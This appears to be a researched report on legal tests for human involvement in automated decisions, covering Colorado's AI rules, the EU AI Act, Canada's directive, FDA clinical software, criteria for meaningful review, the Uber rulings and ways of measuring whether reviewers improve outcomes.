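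The adopted rules also extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). They therefore cover borrowers who ask for a payment holiday as well as loan applicants. A company that declines a human review as commercially unreasonable must support that claim with specific evidence.

### The lawsuit against Colorado

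Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the 2024 act, and a court order currently stops him. According to Mondaq (2026), the AI company xAI sued in April, claiming that the act violated free speech, regulated commerce outside the state, was too vague and denied equal protection. The US Department of Justice joined the case on 24 April. Three days later, the court approved an agreement in which the attorney general promised not to enforce the act while the challenge was pending.

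The legislature then replaced the act, but the agreement still applies. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) says that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to ask for an injunction, and can amend its complaint if necessary. Counting from 19 November, that period ends on 17 December. The attorney general can't enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion, though the law firm notes that xAI might not file one.

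Companies will therefore have duties under the act from 1 January 2027 that the state may not yet be able to enforce. According to Mondaq, until the end of 2029 the attorney general generally has to give a business 60 days to correct a violation, even after the order lapses, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. Applicants can't sue under the act.

### The European and Canadian versions

The EU AI Act uses a similar phrase differently, to exempt some systems from its high-risk category. An annex lists high-risk uses, including assessing creditworthiness, recruiting staff and triaging emergency patients. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also do one of four limited jobs: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed,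 detect departures from past decision patterns without replacing a completed human assessment, or prepare for an assessment.

This exemption doesn't cover listed systems that profile people, which are always high-risk. Profiling includes any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's finances, work or health. A model that predicts whether a borrower will default therefore doesn't qualify for the exemption, however little weight loan officers give it. Software that converts CVs into a common format probably qualifies.

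The developer also applies the EU test before selling the product, based on its intended purpose. Colorado's test depends on how a company uses the output in its decisions. If an employer buys a CV ranker and nobody looks at the rankings, the product is still high-risk in the EU, but under Colorado's test its output doesn't influence any decision.

Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Deployers must monitor the systems and tell people about their use. A person who receives a significant decision based on a listed system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

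Canada's directive covers any technology that "assists or replaces" the judgment of a federal official in an administrative decision, however small its influence, so a department can't leave its scope by adding a reviewer or giving the score less weight. The requirements depend on the system's likely effects. The department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person has to make the final decision at the two upper levels.

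Under Article 22, human involvement determines whether the restrictions apply. Canada's directive applies to a system whether or not a person is involved, and may require human involvement among other things. The Canadian approach seems better because a department first asks how much harm a wrong decision would do, and then whether the decision needs a person. But it depends on departments honestly answering a questionnaire about their own systems.

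### Can the user check the basis of the output?

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must support a health professional rather than a patient, and it can't analyse medical images or certain signals, such as a heart trace. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

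If software that recommends an antibiotic also shows the laboratory results and treatment guideline behind its recommendation, a doctor can follow the reasoning and notice that the patient has an allergy missing from the record. If it shows only the name of a drug and a confidence of 91 per cent, she can agree or disagree but has no reasoning to check.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, loosened its reading of the exemption in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had excluded software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new guidance, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is sensible because adding bad options wouldn't make the doctor's judgment more independent.

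Software that fails the test is a medical device, and its manufacturer may need the FDA's authorisation before selling it. This does not give the patient a right to notice or appeal. A product can pass even if busy doctors never open the page that explains its recommendations, because the test concerns only what the software enables them to do.

### Three systems under every test

Some of these laws wouldn't apply to some of the systems below, for reasons unrelated to the tests. Canada's directive doesn't bind banks, for instance, and Colorado generally exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law. The table assumes that every law applies to every system, so that only the tests differ.

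In the first system, software refuses a loan because the predicted probability of default is above 10 per cent, and no employee sees the file. In the second, software ranks 200 CVs, and a recruiter, who can open all of them, mostly interviews candidates near the top. In the third, a hospital's software uses patients' records to estimate who is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts a doctor, who examines the patient and decides on treatment.

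| Test | Automatic credit refusal | CV ranking read by a recruiter | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK data protection law: is there no meaningful human involvement? | Law applies | Law applies if her reading is a formality | Law doesn't apply, because the doctor examines the patient |
| California: does the software substantially replace the person? | Law applies | Law applies unless she analyses the CVs as well as the ranking and can depart from it | Law doesn't apply if the doctor does the same with the alert |
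| Colorado: did the output materially influence the decision? | Law applies | Law presumably applies to anyone she rejects who ranked low | Law presumably applies if the doctor sees the alert and treats the patient |
| EU AI Act: is the system exempt from the high-risk rules? | Not exempt, because it profiles people | Not exempt, for the same reason | Not exempt, for the same reason |
| Canada: does it assist or replace human judgment? | Replaces it | Assists it | Assists it |
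| US clinical software: can the user check the basis? | No, because there is no user | Yes, if the software shows why it ranked each CV where it did | Probably not in time |

Every law covers the credit refusal, so only the consequences differ for that system. A lender might need a lawful ground in Germany and an appeal route in Britain. Under Canada's directive, the software could keep refusing applicants by itself if the assessment put it at a low level, but not at a high one.

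The CV ranking is the hardest to classify because the first two rows depend on how the recruiter works. An EU employer also has to consider the SCHUFA ruling, under which a score can itself be the decision if the person who receives it almost always follows it. Colorado's law avoids most of this difficulty, but only by applying its duties even to careful recruiters.

The tests' results differ most for the sepsis alert. A doctor who examines the patient easily satisfies the first two tests. But the alert brought her to the bedside, so it influenced what happened. It probably also fails the American clinical test, because a doctor who must act quickly has little time to work out why a model with dozens of inputs raised the alarm. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as an example of a device.

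In Colorado, the alert's classification would make little practical difference. The hospital would have to give patients a general notice in advance, but it wouldn't have to send an explanation afterwards, because treating someone for sepsis isn't an adverse outcome. A patient for whom no alert sounded has the most reason to want an explanation. Nobody reviewed an output about him, and he may never learn that the software assessed him and didn't flag him. A lawyer could argue that the software filtered what the doctor saw, but doctors also find sepsis on their ordinary rounds, so his case differs from that of the job applicants whose files no recruiter opened.

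### What each test rewards

Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 applicants a year. An employee would need about 33 hours a year to confirm each refusal in 12 seconds, but 2,500 hours to spend 15 minutes on each file. If either kind of review takes the bank outside Article 22, the bank has an obvious reason to choose the 12-second one.

Regulators reject token involvement, so a nominal reviewer doesn't legally count as human involvement. But someone has to detect that the review is token, and the evidence is in the bank's own records. A bank's incentive to add a nominal reviewer therefore depends on how likely a regulator is to check and on what the bank would lose by admitting that software makes the decisions. Britain has reduced that loss. California has defined the reviewer's task more closely, which makes token review easier to expose, but a company that meets the definition is still entirely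 exempt from the rules on automated decisions.

When a law's coverage depends on whether a system influences a decision, adding a nominal reviewer brings little benefit, because the score has the same influence with or without her. But this test also extends legal duties to minor uses. Barnes & Thornburg warn that a hiring manager may bring her employer under Colorado's act by asking a general AI platform to rank some applicants, even if she then interviews them herself and makes her own choice. The employer may not know she did this. If she rejects 195 of 200 applicants, the employer could have to explain each of the 195 rejections.

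Such explanations are more useful for some decisions than for others. An applicant who learns that software ranked her low because it misread her employment dates can have the error corrected, but learning only that the ranking was "one of several factors" helps her very little. If nearly every company posts a notice that it uses automated tools, people will probably stop reading the notices, much as they have with privacy policies.

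### The dispute over Colorado's rules

Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, welcomed the choice of Standard 2 but attacked the presumption in the October draft. His main objection is that it confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as the software for her own reasons would fall under the presumption merely because the two agree. He argues that the presumption "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it", because the reviewer and the software will agree more often the more accurate they both are.

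Agreement between software and a human decision-maker proves little about whether the software influenced the decision. If the software and a recruiter each reject 80 of 100 applicants and judge them in unrelated ways, they will still agree on 68 of them on average. A presumption based on agreement can also miss real influence. Suppose a loan officer would have lent 10,000 but lends 6,000 after software recommends 4,000. Her decision doesn't match the recommendation, but the recommendation probably reduced the amount she lent.

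Crenshaw also argues that the presumption weakens the incentive to have people review outputs, because it applies whether or not a company pays for careful review. This is partly true, but a company that reviews carefully can rebut the presumption, which should be harder for one that doesn't. The rule only decides who has to produce evidence, and the company has that evidence, whereas the rejected applicants in the German credit-score cases did not.

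The Chamber wanted the department to replace the condition that the output match the outcome with conditions on the reviewer's authority, expertise, independent analysis and power to reject the result. These are close to California's conditions for human involvement. Colorado would then have kept the words "materially influence" but tested the reviewer's role instead, and having a qualified reviewer would again have put a system outside the definition. Standard 2 already partly takes this approach.

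The Chamber also asked the department to exclude altogether tools that apply fixed criteria chosen by people, such as an eligibility cut-off. That is reasonable for a minimum grade average, but when the cut-off applies to a model's prediction, the exclusion has the same problem as the ICO's exception for simple rules. The Chamber also wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. Businesses got about six weeks, along with a statement in the October cover letter that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw notes is not binding.

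In October 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed joint comments on the proposed rules. They called the rules a positive step but argued that deployers could use some provisions to evade their responsibilities. EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams told the public hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility for harm.

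For example, under Standard 2, an employer needs to show that an experienced manager with the power to decide looked at substantial other information, and that the outcome was consistent with it. Almost every CV contains something consistent with a rejection, so a manager who followed the ranking and then skimmed the CVs could produce all of that evidence afterwards, perhaps by ticking a box marked "independently reviewed".

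A judgment that the manager recorded before seeing the ranking would address both complaints better. Standard 1 listed this kind of record as evidence for rebuttal. It protects a careful reviewer who happened to agree with the software, which is the Chamber's concern, and it is harder to invent afterward than a claim to have considered everything.

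## Judging whether a person's involvement is meaningful

A manager who skims CVs and ticks "independently reviewed" leaves the same record as one who studied every application. To tell them apart, an assessor has to find out what each manager knew and could have changed. Regulators, legislators and researchers have written several lists of things to check.

### Six lists of criteria

The Article 29 Working Party's 2017 guidelines on automated decisions give the shortest list of criteria: a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider the data behind it.

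Wagner quoted these guidelines and went further, with seven signs of quasi-automation. In his view, a person is more likely to be a rubber stamp if she:

- has little time for each case;
- lacks the qualifications for the task;
- carries heavy legal liability if something goes wrong;
- gets little support with tiring or distressing work;
- has to adapt to the system, when the system should suit her;
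- can't see all the relevant information;
- lacks the authority to change the result, or hardly ever uses it.

The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 proposed five criteria for meaningful involvement. The reviewer should assess the decision while she can still affect it, be able to influence the outcome, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take account of the data and factors behind the decision. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO planned to publish final guidance in the summer. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, should follow in 2027 at the earliest.

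*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), has the longest list. It turns the criteria into dozens of questions about an organisation's staff, software, procedures and management.

The other two lists are in American law. California's definition of human involvement, covered in the previous section, applies to someone who takes part in the original decision. Colorado's act describes the person who reconsiders a decision after someone challenges it. According to the law firm Duane Morris (2026), this reviewer must have the power to approve, modify or override the decision, look at the available primary evidence, and not default to the software's output.

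All six lists include authority, information and competence in some form. They differ more on how long the reviewer has, when she gets involved, and what she stands to gain or lose by disagreeing:

| List | Time | Timing | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines (2017) | Not mentioned | The organisation should record the stage at which a person is involved | Not mentioned |
| Wagner's seven signs (2019) | Less time makes quasi-automation more likely | Not mentioned | Heavy liability and poor support are warning signs |
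| Dutch tool (2025) | Enough for the kind of decision, with no fixed minimum | Before the final decision, and ideally not only as a check on the output | Staff shouldn't fear punishment for overruling the system |
| UK draft (2026) | Not mentioned | Before the organisation applies the decision | Not mentioned |
| California | Not mentioned | Before the decision | Not mentioned |
| Colorado | Deadlines for the company, but no minimum for the reviewer | After an adverse decision, on request | Draft rules protect the reviewer from pressure and retaliation |

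Most of the official lists leave out time. A regulator could fairly read the information criterion as covering it, since a reviewer who had no time to read a file can't have taken it into account. An explicit time criterion would still be easier to enforce, because computer logs record how long a file was open but not what the reviewer was thinking.

### Authority, information and competence

A reviewer can have formal authority and still be unable to use it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of a manager who receives an automatic email about an underperforming employee. He sees immediately that the alert is linked to the wrong person, but nobody has told him how to correct the system. Authority can also be too narrow. If the software offers a loan officer only "accept" and "decline", she can't propose a smaller loan, even if she often did so before the bank installed it.

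According to the 2017 guidelines as Wagner quotes them, a reviewer needs "all the available input and output data", whereas the Dutch regulator cites them for all the data relevant to the decision. Relevance is the more practical standard, because nobody can weigh all the thousands of data points a model may use. The reviewer may also have to look for relevant facts outside the model's data. In one Dutch example, software marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer because he clocked in late, but the reviewer can see that he had a dentist's appointment. The Dutch regulator warns that if reviewers cannot decide which facts are relevant, the decision may still count as solely automated.

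The reviewer needs information about the system as well as the person. Under Colorado's act, she must be able to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the main factors that produced it, but the company can keep its source code secret. Draft rules from August 2026, which the state later revised, would have barred her from using automated decision-making technology in her review. This would have stopped a company from using one model to approve another's output, but it might also have denied her a tool that could help her find mistakes.

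Competence includes understanding both the subject of the decision and the algorithm. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens points out that evaluating an algorithm can be harder than making the decision without it, and that a specialist such as a doctor may not be able to master both. It suggests that the people who decide cases could work in a team with colleagues who understand the software. An assessor can ask whether an individual reviewer could make the decision without the algorithm and knows how often the algorithm is wrong. A loan officer who couldn't judge an application alone and doesn't know the algorithm's error rate has little basis for disagreeing with it.

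### How much time is enough?

Wagner supports his time criterion with three cases. The first is partly self-driving cars, whose drivers need about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds for adequate control, so they can't do much about an emergency two seconds away. He concludes that the driver is there partly to reassure the public and to be liable for accidents. The second case is Facebook's content moderators, who often had only a few seconds for each post. Software also selected the posts they reviewed, based partly on how many users had complained.

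The third case is the border search. Guards take an average of 12 seconds to judge a traveller, and Wagner infers that they would have little longer to assess an algorithm's output. That seems plausible for a queue at passport control, but the average doesn't measure how long officers spend on passengers the software has flagged. His stronger point is that officers have influence only after the search. Some can adjust the algorithm once they see which searches found something, but this doesn't help a passenger they have already searched.

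The time a review needs depends on the mistakes it is supposed to catch. In another Dutch example, an algorithm treats an unusually high amount as a sign of fraud, and a person could recognise in five seconds that somebody put a comma in the wrong place. Checking whether a self-employed applicant's income will last could take an hour. The Dutch regulator therefore doesn't set a minimum time, and a company can't justify a time limit without saying which errors its reviewers should find.

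### Helping to make a decision or correcting it

The phrase "human in the loop" covers people with very different roles. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes distinguishing these roles by what happens if the person does nothing. If the process can't produce a decision without her, she is "in the loop" and her role is constitutive. If the process produces a decision by default but she can stop or change it, she is "on the loop" and her role is corrective.

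Baum and Laux compare the constitutive role to a gate and the corrective role to a switch. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the loan officer is a gate at level 5, where refusals need her approval, and a switch at level 6, where she can only veto them. On the scale, this is one more step towards automation, but they argue that it is a change in kind.

An officer who clicks "confirm" without reading is still a gate, because no refusal goes out without the click, but her involvement isn't meaningful. Baum and Laux therefore argue that a well-prepared person with a switch may protect people better than a careless one at a gate. They add that Article 22, as worded, is only about whether a person was in the chain, whereas the EU AI Act requires effective oversight. Regulators have already narrowed this difference by refusing to count token involvement under Article 22.

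A person can also use a switch at different times:

| When the person intervenes | At the bank | Can she change this applicant's outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| While the system is running | She stops a refusal before it goes out | Yes |
| At a later review | She audits last month's refusals and adjusts the model | No, only later applicants' outcomes |
| In advance | She sets limits on what the software may refuse, and revises them after seeing the results | No, because she doesn't consider anyone's case |

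Only stopping a refusal before it goes out meets the ICO's requirement on timing. Later audits and limits set in advance may do more good overall, because an audit that finds a faulty model could help thousands of later applicants, while an officer reading one file helps at most one. But the law protects the individual applicant, who gains nothing from an improvement made after her refusal.

A switch also makes careful review harder to prove. If an officer reads a file and decides to let the refusal go out, the log may look the same as if she hadn't read the file. The ICO wants organisations to record how a person was involved, so a company that relies on a switch would need to record that she read the file even when she didn't intervene.

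Baum and Laux add a second distinction, between people who form their own judgment alongside a system and people who think through it. Their test is whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgment independently. A loan officer who reads an applicant's accounts and then looks at the score passes this test. If she knows the applicant only through a model's summary, her opinion depends on what the summary contains. A surgeon who sees the edge of a tumour through an augmented-reality display also thinks through a system, and may do better work because of it. But the surgeon and the officer who has only the summary are both poorly placed to notice when the system is wrong.

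### What the reviewer stands to lose

Reviewers who have the power to overrule an algorithm may still have good reasons not to. Poland's public employment offices introduced an algorithm to profile job seekers, and staff rarely overruled it. The handbook told them that the system recorded every change they made. According to research that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites, a trainer warned them not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves".

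An employer can also push reviewers towards a particular outcome. In a Dutch example, a company that assesses insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. Colorado's August draft barred managers from steering the reviewer's decision and required the company to protect her from retaliation. It also required that, where feasible, the reviewer be neither the person who made the original decision nor that person's subordinate.

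Wagner's third sign, heavy liability, is less obvious, since fear of being sued might make a reviewer more careful. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the danger a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to a failure takes the blame despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

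One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-room light went off when the system signaled a valve to close, so operators thought the valve had closed. It was stuck open, and the operators got much of the blame. A loan officer could be in a similar position if the bank holds her responsible for refusals based on data it never showed her.

Liability alone is weak evidence of quasi-automation. Surgeons carry heavy liability, and few people would call them rubber stamps. Liability becomes a warning sign when the person held responsible for a mistake has little power to prevent it. An assessor should also check whether one kind of mistake is riskier for that person than another. If a bank investigates officers who wrongly overturn a refusal but never those who wrongly confirm one, an officer's safest choice is to confirm every refusal.

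The Dutch regulator would keep some consequences for reviewers, because an organisation has to be able to check the quality of their work. But it warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm. Checking a random sample of files, whether or not the reviewer agreed with the system, could reduce this effect.

### Meaningful human control

The philosophical idea behind several of these criteria comes from debates about weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on autonomy in British weapon systems. The phrase soon became central to United Nations discussions of autonomous weapons, but governments disagreed about what it required, and the United States objected that it was subjective and ambiguous.

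In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase more exactly with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the whole system, both machines and people, to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. Their account builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if it results from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own.

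Suppose an applicant missed three loan payments because she was in hospital, and the bank agrees that these shouldn't count against her. The bank's process tracks that reason if pointing it out would change the result. Tracking fails if the model counts the missed payments anyway and the loan officer can't correct it, even though the officer is sitting at the screen. Tracing fails if the officer doesn't understand the model, the developer doesn't know how the bank uses it, and no manager accepts responsibility for combining the model with the officer's work.

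This account doesn't require a person to be involved in every case. A bank could program its software to check why payments were missed and disregard those missed because of illness, and put a manager who understands the software in charge of it. Both conditions might then hold for an applicant whose file nobody read, but the decision to refuse her would still be solely automated under Article 22. A loan officer's review could also satisfy the timing criterion when neither condition held.

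The two conditions therefore can't replace the legal test. They are more useful for explaining that a reviewer's job is to respond to good reasons the software would miss. An organisation that can't name any such reasons is unlikely to know what information or training its reviewers need.

### Should a real reviewer regularly disagree?

Wagner's seventh sign goes further than most of the official criteria. He argues that a reviewer should have the authority to change the result and "should actually do so on a regular basis". If she disagrees only very rarely, he thinks it highly likely that she has too little real power.

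This works well for a system that often makes mistakes. If most of the passengers whom a border algorithm flags turn out to be innocent, an officer who searches every one of them can't explain it by saying that the software is nearly always right. But for a very accurate system the criterion can give the wrong answer. Suppose software proposes 10,000 refusals, of which 100 are wrong, and four reviewers each check all of them:

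| Reviewer | Override rate | Wrong decisions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 0% | 100 |
| Overturns 80 of the 100 wrong refusals and no others | 0.8% | 20 |
| Overturns 80 refusals at random | 0.8% | About 178 |
| Overturns 80 of the 100 wrong refusals, and 495 correct ones | 5.75% | 515 |

The reviewer who leaves only 20 errors disagrees with the software less than once in a hundred files, so Wagner's criterion would count against her. The reviewer who disagrees most often leaves five times as many errors as the software would have made alone, despite looking the most independent. The override rate also can't distinguish the best reviewer from the one who picks files at random.

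A company that wants to explain a low override rate in this way has to show that its software is that accurate, and it can't use its reviewers' agreement as proof. If they confirm 99.5 per cent of refusals without reading them, their agreement is not evidence that the software is accurate. The company also has to measure accuracy against the right target. The health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied predicted costs well, but a doctor who knew what the programme was for would still have had good reason to overrule the algorithm often.

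The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has a better version of the criterion, under which a reviewer must be free to overrule the system and must do so when necessary. It treats a count of overrides as a starting point for investigation. One way to investigate further is to add files with deliberate errors and see whether the reviewer catches them. If she overturns few real refusals but finds most of the planted errors, her low override rate probably reflects good software. If she confirms the planted errors too, she isn't checking the files properly, however accurate the software is.

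### How courts and regulators have judged reviewers

The leading court rulings concern drivers whom Uber removed from its platform for suspected fraud. Uber argued that the decisions were not solely automated because a specialist team had reviewed them. A court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was not much more than a "purely symbolic act".

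The appeal judges noted that staff in Kraków had made the decisions remotely and that the drivers had had no chance to be heard. Uber also hadn't made clear what qualifications and knowledge those staff had. The ruling therefore depended on whether the staff had enough information and competence, and on who had to prove it. Uber could show that people had taken part, but not that they had been in a position to reach a different conclusion.

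The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they don't adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022, and for not telling them enough about those decisions. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers when it flagged possible fraud, and blocked some with low ratings temporarily or permanently. The decisions involved a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority.

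Uber disputes part of this. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that its policies include human reviews and a chance to challenge a suspension. Uber also says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. It is appealing the fine.

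If the regulator has the facts right, this case is easier than the one before the Court of Appeal, because there was no reviewer whose work had to be assessed. It is still relevant to when a review should happen. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a person should have looked at these decisions first. A driver who successfully challenges a suspension after three days has still lost three days' income. The fine is a poor measure of how serious the lack of review was, because the published decision doesn't divide it between the automated decisions and the failure to inform drivers.

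Together, the cases suggest that a company that relies on its reviewers should be able to say who they are, what they know, what they saw and when. Colorado's August draft would have required similar records. According to Duane Morris, these include the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the evidence available to the reviewer, and a written justification for approving, modifying or overriding the output.

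### A reviewer with 300 files a day

Suppose a bank's software proposes to refuse 300 loan applications a day, and one reviewer has to check them all. She works 7.5 hours, or 27,000 seconds, which leaves 90 seconds for each file if she takes no breaks. An assessor visits the bank and finds the following:

| Criterion | What the assessor finds | Result | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | She can overturn any refusal without a manager's approval | Holds, at least on paper | Refusals she has overturned, and whether anyone reversed her |
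| Information | She sees the score, its main reasons and the application form, but bank statements take 40 seconds to open in another program | Fails for most files | Logs of the documents she opened |
| Competence | She is an experienced loan officer and has had training on the model's weaknesses | Holds | Training records, and some files that she decides without seeing the score |
| Time | She has an average of 90 seconds | Fails for any file that needs more than a glance | The time she spent on each file |
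| Timing | No refusal goes out until she confirms it | Holds | The times of her confirmations and of the letters, and what happens to files she doesn't reach |
| Incentives | Confirming takes one click, while overturning requires a written explanation that takes four minutes and goes to her manager | Fails | Her targets and appraisals, and what happened to colleagues who overturned refusals |

At 240 words a minute, she can read 360 words in 90 seconds. If she opens the bank statements, she has 50 seconds left, enough for 200 words. She can notice that an applicant is 17, or that someone has typed a monthly income of €30 instead of €3,000. She can't work out whether a self-employed applicant's income is stable, the kind of question where her experience would be most useful.

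Having to explain each refusal she overturns leaves her even less time to find other mistakes. If she overturns 30 in a day, she spends two hours writing, and the time for reading falls to 66 seconds a file. Her manager also looks only at the cases in which she disagreed with the software, which gives her a further reason to agree with it.

The bank might say that the reviewer spends longer on difficult files, so the assessor should ask for the time spent on each file as well as the average. If she spent 20 seconds on each of 270 files and 12 minutes on each of the other 30, the average would still be 90 seconds. Her involvement could well be meaningful for the 30 applicants, but it is hard to see how it could be for most of the 270. The ICO expects the reviewer to apply its criteria every time she makes a decision about a person, so careful work on some files doesn't make up for a lack of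 it on others.

The assessor should also sit beside the bank's reviewer while she works through several files, and ask what would have made her change each result. The bank can argue that her involvement in those refusals was meaningful if she can name facts she had time to check, such as an applicant's age, but not if she can only repeat the reasons the software displayed.

On these facts, the assessor should treat most of the refusals as solely automated. The reviewer's authority and experience don't compensate for the criteria that fail, because they are of little use if she can't discover that a refusal is wrong. The bank could change her incentives at little cost by requiring a short note for a random sample of files, whichever way she decides. Allowing enough time for each file would cost more. If a proper review takes ten minutes, one person can do 45 a day, and the bank would need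 seven reviewers for the work it now gives to one.

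## Measuring whether reviewers change and improve outcomes

Suppose the bank hires its seven reviewers and gives them ten minutes for each file. To judge whether their salaries are well spent, it needs to know whether they change which applicants get loans, and whether those changes are improvements. A reviewer with plenty of time, information and authority can satisfy every legal criterion and still make worse decisions than the software would have made alone.

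### One override rate, two opposite results

Suppose software proposes an outcome for 1,000 loan applications and is right in 900 of them. Two reviewers each check all 1,000 and override 50:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Errors corrected | 20 | 45 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 30 | 5 |
| Right decisions after review | 890 | 940 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 94% |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 5 per cent, and both affect what happens to applicants. But reviewer A makes the bank's decisions less accurate than the software's alone, while reviewer B cuts the number of errors from 100 to 60.

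If a case has only two possible outcomes, an override is right whenever the software was wrong. Let o be the override rate and q the share of overrides that are right. Review then changes accuracy by:

o(2q − 1)

For reviewer A this is 0.05 × (0.8 − 1), a loss of one percentage point, and for reviewer B it is 0.05 × (1.8 − 1), a gain of four. A reviewer therefore improves accuracy only if more than half of her overrides are right, which is difficult when the software is usually right. Someone who overrode 50 files at random would correct about 5 errors and replace about 45 correct outputs with wrong ones. Reviewer A corrects four times as many errors as that, so she has some skill, but the bank would still be more accurate if she confirmed every output.

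Accuracy counts every error equally, but in the earlier example the bank gained only €100 on a repaid loan and lost €900 on a default. If all of reviewer B's overrides turn refusals into loans, the 45 good loans earn €4,500 and the 5 bad ones lose €4,500, so the bank gains nothing from them despite her 94 per cent accuracy. If all of reviewer A's overrides turn loans into refusals, she prevents 20 defaults worth €18,000 and gives up €3,000 on 30 good borrowers. The bank is €15,000 better off, although its accuracy has fallen and 30 people have lost loans they would have repaid. Anyone who measures whether review improves outcomes must first decide how much each kind of error matters, and to whom.

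### Three stronger tests

An override rate also can't show how often a reviewer agreed with the software only because she had seen its proposal. Researchers and employers can use three designs that reveal more:

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Show the output in randomly chosen cases and hide it in the others | Whether the output changes people's decisions, and whether they make fewer errors with it | Exactly how well the system would do alone |
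| Compare the person, the system and the two together | Whether each adds anything to the other | Whether the result would hold for busier staff or different cases |
| Plant known errors | Whether reviewers catch errors of that kind | How common those errors are in real files |

The first test gets around much of the missing-outcome problem. Suppose the bank shows its officers the default score in 1,000 randomly chosen applications and hides it in another 1,000. Nobody knows how many of each thousand would repay a loan, because the officers refuse some of them. But chance decided which applicants went into which group, so the number should be about the same in both. Call it N:

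| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Loans repaid | 630 | 650 |
| Loans that default | 70 | 50 |
| Good applicants refused | N − 630 | N − 650 |
| Total errors | N − 560 | N − 600 |

The officers make 40 fewer errors with the score, whatever N is, so the bank can say that the score helps without knowing how many errors they make in total. It can't make the same comparison for the software alone. If the software would have lent to 100 people whom the officers refused, the bank can calculate only a range for the software's performance, because those people have no repayment records and anywhere from none to all of them might have defaulted.

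The result of the second test depends on which comparison the bank makes. Suppose officers are right in 80 per cent of cases, the software in 90 per cent and officers with the software in 87 per cent. Giving officers the software was a good idea because it raised their accuracy by seven points. But the software is three points more accurate without their review, so on accuracy alone the bank would do better not to keep the officers. A vendor could accurately cite the first comparison, and a critic of human review could accurately cite the second.

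Planting errors takes fewer resources than the other two tests, and an employer can correct the mistakes before they affect a real applicant. The employer should also count how often the reviewer overturns files known to be correct, since someone who rejected every output would catch every planted error. A small sample gives only an imprecise estimate. If a reviewer catches 18 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. The errors also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who notices that an applicant's age is 170 may still miss a wrong but believable income.

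### When a recommendation changes decisions by itself

Judges learn something about a defendant from a risk score, but if they also see the recommendation "release," they may respond to being told what to do. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separated these two effects by studying a change of law in Kentucky.

Kentucky's judges already had access to a prediction of whether each defendant had a low, moderate or high risk of missing court or being arrested again. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not require low- and moderate-risk defendants to post money bail to leave jail. It made no such recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the method of calculating risk stayed the same. If recommendations affect decisions only by providing information, judges who already knew the risk level should not have changed their decisions.

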